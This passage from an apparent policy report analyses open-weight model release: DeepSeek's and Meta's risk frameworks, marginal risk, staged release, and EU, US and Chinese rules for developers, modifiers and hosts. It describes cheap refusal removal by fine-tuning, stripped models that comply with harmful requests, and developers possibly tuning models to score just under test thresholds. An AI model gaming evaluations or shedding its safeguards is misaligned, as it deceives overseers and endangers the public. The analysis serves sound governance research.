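According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has set no fixed numerical limits. In the invented example, a cyberattack score of 57 would be one point below the baseline. Whether this makes the model L1 depends on the margin of error, which tests the evaluators chose and how hard they tried to get a good result. Fixed limits would make it harder to reinterpret a result after seeing it, although they wouldn't remove these choices, and a developer could train a model to score just under them.

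DeepSeek keeps the teams that test models separate from those that manage releases, which should make the testing more independent. The committee is less independent, because it includes people from the product and operations teams and does not have to include outside experts. Liu questions whether any company will follow its own rules when safety conflicts with its commercial interests.

DeepSeek also doesn't have to publish its safety margin. Each model card must summarize the test results and give the reasons for the release. Outsiders can check these, but they may not learn how close DeepSeek thinks an L3 model is to the red line. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what a model can almost do could help an attacker. DeepSeek could show the full analysis to an outside group under a confidentiality agreement, and it has already paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro.

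### Meta's rule and other approaches

Under its first rules, from 2025, Meta would limit internal access to a model that posed a high risk and not release it until protective measures had reduced the risk to moderate. If the risk was critical, Meta would stop development and restrict the model to a small number of experts, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*.

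Meta's earlier framework classed a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This test was very hard to meet, and once one company had built such a model, a second could argue that its own was not unique. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, bases its thresholds on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. A model can now be over the threshold even if others like it exist, so Meta's rule depends less than DeepSeek's on what other companies have published.

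Unlike DeepSeek, Meta applies the same standards to open releases, controlled access and closed models. It can still approve a model for hosting but not for open release if the risk is acceptable only with a filter in place. But evaluators have to remember to assess the weights without the filter, and DeepSeek's separate approvals make this harder to forget.

Guancha reports that two other companies, Alibaba and Tencent, have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of open release. In November, Z.AI and Concordia AI argued for lower trigger levels for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Those lower levels would cover some models that DeepSeek puts in L1 or L2.

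Written policies of this kind are often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of twelve developers against established risk-management practices. A developer that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median score.

### The dispute over marginal risk

DeepSeek's tiers give an official role to an old argument for publishing weights, which is that a release does little harm if people can already download something similar. The argument is sound when a criminal can get equally good help from ten other models, because withholding the eleventh then protects hardly anyone and denies everyone else the benefits of the release.

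The best evidence for this side is OpenAI's finding that even a deliberately altered gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, though gpt-oss was not a frontier model.

#### What openness offers

Much research on safeguards depends on published weights. Qi's team needed the TAR model's weights to find its weaknesses, and Concordia AI could not test altered copies of V4 Pro through an interface. Without open weights, the public would have to rely largely on developers' accounts of how well their safeguards work.

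In its policy, DeepSeek cites privacy, less dependence on a single supplier and benefits for defence as reasons to release the weights. Network defenders can run a model on their own machines and adapt it, and the wider community can build new safety tools.

Releasing weights probably helps defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. If a model can find a flaw in a program, its maintainers can use the same model to find the flaw first, and can often fix it within days. A new disease is much harder to defend against because vaccines take months at best, and knowing how an attack might work doesn't protect people who haven't been vaccinated. A developer might therefore accept more capability in cyberattack than in biology, although small organisations that are slow to install fixes would still be exposed.

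Supporters also argue that openness keeps markets competitive. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that restricting access to foreign open models would not be effective, and that the United States should remove the hurdles facing its own. Zuckerberg has an obvious interest in this, since Meta announced new open models at the same time, but the competition is real. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judged that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or even passed their rivals. If one country's companies stopped releasing weights, users could download another country's models.

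If a rival would release a similar model anyway, that is a good reason to doubt that one developer's restraint will achieve much, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe to publish. Every company can make this argument, and if they all act on it, together they produce the outcome that each called inevitable.

#### How small additions accumulate

Bengio and colleagues' objection is that a series of acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable total. If R₀ is the risk before any of the releases and Rₙ is the risk after the *n*th, then

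marginal risk of release *n* = Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁

total added risk = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose existing models give criminals a 1% chance of carrying out a certain attack in a given year, and each new release increases that chance by a tenth of its current value. The first release raises it to 1.1%, an increase a committee might reasonably call negligible. After ten releases the chance is about 2.6%, even though no single release added more than a quarter of a percentage point, and nobody can withdraw the releases.

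Supporters of open release can reply that the risk from an old model may fall over time, as defenders fix software flaws and screen orders for dangerous materials. The total risk would then be smaller than the sum suggests. But the risk may also rise, because better training methods and tools can make an old model more dangerous than it was at release. Which effect is larger probably differs by area, and a developer can't determine this by testing only its own model.

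Both sides could accept much of this. Comparing a new model with existing ones is a fair way to judge it when it is clearly weaker than they are and no easier to run or alter. The comparison is less useful when the new model is the strongest available, because nothing equivalent is public yet. The developer then needs a limit that doesn't depend on other companies. DeepSeek's red lines could be that limit if the company applied them to every release.

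People still disagree about how much harm users would do with released weights. Supporters of open release can point to how little damage anyone has traced to open-weight models, and opponents can reply that much of the damage would be untraceable.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release means giving more people access to a model, or fuller access, over time. Tiered release means giving different people different access at the same time, as Anthropic does by offering Fable to everyone and Mythos only to approved organisations. Developers can combine the two. The table shows one possible order of stages, though few developers would use them all.

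| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by its own staff, including on altered copies | What the model can do without refusals and with extra training | Everything |
| Tests by outsiders on the developer's machines | What its own staff missed | Everything, as long as the weights stay there |
| Hosted access for approved customers | How skilled people use the model in real work | Access, though not harm already done |
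| Hosted access for everyone | Common kinds of misuse, new ways past the safeguards, and needless refusals | Access, though not harm already done |
| Weights for selected organisations | How the model behaves on other people's machines and after ordinary fine-tuning | Very little, if anyone passes on a copy |
| Weights for everyone | Whatever users and researchers choose to report | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

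Several companies already offer models as a hosted service before releasing the weights. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reported that Meta intended to release closed versions of its next models first, partly to manage safety risks, and open versions later. By August 2026, Meta was also releasing the weights of less capable models first. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

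A stage is useful only if the developer has time to learn from it and is willing to change its plans. When British and American government testers reported on Kimi K3, Moonshot had four days to consider the results before its own deadline for publishing the weights. Announcing the date of the last stage in advance makes it harder to delay, because customers start to plan around the release and postponing it becomes embarrassing.

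How long should a developer wait? Delay is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has found, *q* is the chance that another stage would reveal it, *H* is the extra harm that publication would then cause, and *c* is the benefit lost by waiting. If *p* is 5% and *q* is 50%, the left side is *H*/40. A three-month delay then makes sense if the possible harm is greater than 120 months, or ten years, of the model's benefits. For a small model that translates documents, it almost certainly isn't. For one that could help someone start an epidemic, it could easily be.

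The dispute over marginal risk is partly about *H*, which is small if an equally dangerous model is already available and just as easy to use. The formula also implies that waiting, however long, doesn't help if the extra stage can't reveal the problem, because *q* is then close to zero.

A hosted stage is a limited test when the danger comes from altering the weights. The host can watch people try to get past its filters and repair the filters afterwards, but it doesn't see what they would do with a copy they could retrain. The people most interested in altering the model can also wait for the download. Six months without incident on a hosted service are therefore good evidence that the service is safe, but much weaker evidence that the weights are safe to release.

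A developer that publishes the weights also loses the ability to repair other people's copies when it learns of a problem. Cheng reports that after a release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about its models and accept problem reports through a published contact address. It can use this information to improve its next model or to warn people about the current one.

A developer therefore can't treat the last stage as a slightly larger version of the one before it. It has to get the evidence it needs about altered copies from the stages at the top of the table, where its own staff or trusted outsiders can remove the refusals, train the model on dangerous subjects and still delete the result.

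## Rules for developers, modifiers and hosts

Laws are harder to withdraw than a company's own release policy, which the company can drop at any time. But as of December 2026, the laws that apply to open-weight models place most of their duties on the original developer. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result usually has no legal duty specific to AI.

| Who | European Union | United States | China |
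|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Extra duties for the most capable models, even if the weights are public | A voluntary federal framework, and reporting duties in California for the largest models | Duties mainly when it offers a public service |
| Person who strips a copy | Usually none under the AI Act | None specific to stripped models | Few, unless they offer a public service |
| Site that shares the file | Must deal with notices of illegal content | None specific to stripped models | General duties of online platforms |
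| Company that hosts a stripped model | Rules for AI systems, including bans on certain uses | No federal duty specific to stripped models | Registration, content and testing rules |
| User | Criminal law | Criminal law | Criminal law |

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of general-purpose models must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence can skip both kinds of documentation and the representative. To qualify, it must let people use, modify and share the model, charge nothing for it, and publish the weights and information about the model's design and use.

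The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Developers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, whether or not they plan to publish the weights.

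A developer over the threshold can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones and should be exempt from these duties. This argument is most useful to companies whose open-weight models trail the best hosted models. The Commission can reject it, but the outcome depends partly on what other companies have built, as with DeepSeek's tiers.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for developers to use protections that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they will release the model. They must guard the weights against theft until they publish or delete them. The code doesn't forbid publishing the weights, but a developer that intends to do so can hardly count ordinary refusals as protections that withstand adversarial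 pressure.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office has mostly preferred technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when discussions fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

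Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. By then, people will have had copies of some of those models for more than three years, and no order restricting access will affect those copies.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when a person who modifies a model takes on the legal duties of its provider. The modification must cause a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses one third as much computing as training the original model did. The figure was still in the Commission's FAQ in April 2026 and appears unchanged since.

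A rough calculation shows how far removal falls below it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In this example, a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Someone then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, a generous amount for removing refusals. The costs below assume an Nvidia H100 chip that runs at 40% of its top speed and rents for $3 an hour.

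| Training | Operations | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |
| One third of the original | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | $4.4 million |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | $9 |

The fine-tuning uses 500,000 times less compute than the threshold. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. Editing the weights directly, without further training, uses even less compute than the fine-tuning.

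Modifiers who don't know how much computing the original model took to train use a fallback threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is one third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others. The lower threshold is still about 8,000 times the amount in the example.

Teaching a model a dangerous subject can also take far less compute than the threshold. In the longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models, O'Brien's team used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. A compute threshold can identify someone who has in effect built a new model, but it is a very poor indicator of whether a modification has made an existing model more dangerous.

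The rules could be read more strictly. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that criteria other than computing could also make a change significant. A regulator could argue that removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk changes that risk significantly, however little computing it takes. The Commission's FAQ weighs against this reading, because it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and mentions no trigger except the one-third figure. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

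The Commission could add a second trigger based on tests of the model before and after the change. But ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, as Qi and colleagues found with harmless training data. Under a rule based only on test results, a small business that fine-tunes a customer-service chatbot could count as the provider of a general-purpose model. A trigger that covered only people who publish or sell a model after deliberately removing its refusals would avoid most of that problem, but it would still be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders.

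Making such a person the provider might also achieve less than it seems to. The Commission limits a modifier's documentation duties to the changes and the new training data. The most important duties, testing and reducing risk, apply only if the modified model counts as having systemic risk.

One newer rule depends on use rather than computing power. Since December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A company that offers a stripped model as a service therefore has to prevent those uses, even if it isn't the model's provider. The ban covers systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system, so it's less clear when the ban would apply to someone who uploads only weights.

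### The United States

US federal law doesn't generally require a developer to get permission before publishing weights. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 rules out any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing or distributing models (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The order gave federal agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before a release.

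The framework concerns "covered frontier models", which the government identifies by their cyberattack capabilities, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A model dangerous only in biology would not meet that definition.

The order is tougher on users, directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The relevant criminal laws already existed, and they apply equally whether someone uses a model stripped of its refusals or tricks a hosted one, though local use leaves investigators with less evidence.

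The government can also use export controls, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

California goes further than the federal government. Its law SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

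SB 53 covers open-weight releases, because making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. But the law doesn't require developers to test a copy with its refusals removed. It also defines a frontier developer by how much computing power that person has used or intends to use, so someone who spends $9 removing refusals from a model of this size doesn't become a frontier developer. The state rules may change, because in June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

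The federal government was already cautious about restricting open weights before the current administration. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence on risks, and to keep the ability to act if the risks grew.

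The evidence has changed since then. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its refusals were removed. A government following the 2024 advice would now have to reconsider whether restrictions are justified. These findings don't settle that question, because they don't cover the benefits that NTIA also weighed.

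### China

Chinese rules depend mainly on whether a company offers AI to the public. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers that offer AI services to the public in mainland China responsible for the content their systems produce. They don't cover companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public there.

A 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee sets refusal targets for public AI services. A service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The second target discourages needless refusals, which often follow a clumsy attempt to restore a model's safeguards. Many of the forbidden questions concern political content, so passing the test is not good evidence that a model will refuse to help with a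 weapon. A model stripped of its refusals would almost certainly fail, but people who download the weights outside China do not have to test them.

Official guidance on open-sourcing is less strict. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards officials published in September 2025, supports open-source development. It also recognises that flaws in a published base model can spread to models built on it, and that criminals can misuse such models. It sets no capability limit above which a company must keep its weights private. Companies such as DeepSeek are therefore largely free to decide whether to release their weights, unless Beijing uses export controls like those it proposed in October 2026.

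### Sites that share models and code

Hugging Face is in a better position than most regulators to limit the spread of models stripped of their safeguards, because it can remove a file without proving a crime. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that they had been stripped, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Tags are an unreliable way to count such models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models a year earlier and found that 25 of them had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a raw model its developer had released without safety training. A ban on stripped models would not cover a model like this, which has no refusals to remove. Uploaders could also avoid a search for tags by leaving them out.

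Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't in itself show that someone designed it for any of these purposes. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, another such version from the same uploader was still available to users who accepted certain conditions. Other people's models marketed for attacks were also still available. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated these models differently. If the name was the reason, uploaders can avoid removal by choosing names that don't mention attacks.

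Another part of the policy could be more demanding. Uploaders must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their content could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the rules. ConductAtlas labels this a duty of Australian users, and Australia's online safety standards cover some services that distribute generative AI models. Someone who has removed every refusal from a model would struggle to show that they had taken such steps. The Financial Times, for instance, got a Gemma 3 model with its refusals removed to write stories describing child sexual abuse.

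When its users report a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers removing it, making it less visible, asking for it to be made private, or limiting who can download it. The options short of removal add obstacles for casual users but only slightly inconvenience researchers.

Image models show the risk of relying on voluntary enforcement. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3% of the tools it examined had any moderation (Stan 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). A ban on one site can also move the banned models to another. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

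The code-sharing site GitHub has to deal with the software that removes refusals as well as the results. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows dual-use security material because of its value to education and defence, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse during an attack. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, the creation of child abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed, so a general-purpose tool for removing refusals can stay if its instructions are neutral.

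Both sites' policies depend heavily on the purpose an uploader declares, although a model's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it can do and how readily it complies. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove models' refusals themselves, but he sees a difference between that and distributing the modified models to everyone. Andrew Arditi, who helped establish how refusal works inside models, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about hosting the modified models.

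### What licences permit

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone modify the weights, including to remove refusals, and share the result. Meta's stricter terms for Llama 3.3 prohibit users from removing its safety measures. A person who publishes a version of Llama 3.3 with its refusals removed may therefore be breaking a contract without breaking any AI law.

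Only the developer can usually enforce such a term. It can ask a site to take the copy down, or sue the uploader if it can identify them. If courts decide that copyright doesn't protect weights because they are numbers produced by an automatic process, the developer's position is uncertain. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reviewed ten leading developers and found that all of them published rules on permitted uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

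A stricter licence that bans altering refusals might also put the developer's EU exemption at risk, because the exemption requires a licence that allows modification. This matters only for smaller models, since those with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption. For models with systemic risk, a ban would at least give the developer grounds to request takedowns.

### Should hosts check their customers?

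One proposal would require companies that host models to check any customer using a model with its refusals removed at scale. This is appealing because hosts, unlike sites that only offer model downloads, have a continuing relationship with their customers.

The checks would be most useful for models too large to run on home computers, such as Kimi K3. Hosts abroad could still accept customers without checking them, which limits what one country can achieve alone.

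Checks triggered by use "at scale" would also do more against automated hacking than against terrorism. A criminal using agents to attack hundreds of companies needs a lot of computing and may exceed a usage threshold, while a person planning one attack with explosives might ask only twenty questions. A host worried about terrorism would have to filter requests or check everyone.

Legitimate customers would bear much of the burden of customer checks. Suppose a host has 5,000 customers for its models with refusals removed, and ten of them are criminals. A check that costs $50 per customer stops eight of the criminals but also turns away 3% of the legitimate customers, or about 150.

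| Result of checking all 5,000 | Number |
|---|---|
| Criminals stopped | 8 |
| Legitimate customers turned away | About 150 |
| Cost of the checks | $250,000 |
| Cost per criminal stopped | $31,250 |

With these invented figures, the checks could easily be worth their cost if each criminal would otherwise do millions of dollars of damage. But if half of the criminals turned away moved to another host, the cost per criminal actually stopped would double, and the 150 legitimate customers would still have no access.

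Independent researchers, students and small security firms are the most likely to be turned away, because they have no well-known institution to vouch for them. Some of them find flaws that larger organisations miss. Security teams also use stripped models to imitate attackers, and a delay of several days could leave them behind the criminals they are preparing for. SC Media reported in September 2026 that a company selling hosted stripped models made this argument, saying defenders need to "move as fast as possible". The company lets customers add their own safeguards through a moderation layer.

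Conflicts between these rules and privacy are harder to resolve. A company that offers a stripped model knows what it is selling, so it can check customers' identities without reading their requests. But a cloud company that only rents out chips often doesn't know which model a customer has loaded, and finding out could require inspecting the customer's machines. For a hospital or a law firm, that would defeat the purpose of a private cloud. Checking the identity of customers who spend above a certain amount would be less intrusive than inspection, but it would also cover many people who have never used a stripped model.

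The proposal therefore works best if the duty falls only on companies that themselves offer a model with both high dangerous capability and a high compliance rate, whether someone removed its refusals or its developer never trained it to refuse. Customers would verify their identity and purpose once, universities and professional bodies could vouch for people without an employer, and anyone turned away could appeal. Small models would be exempt, because checking their users would inconvenience researchers without stopping criminals from running the same models at home.
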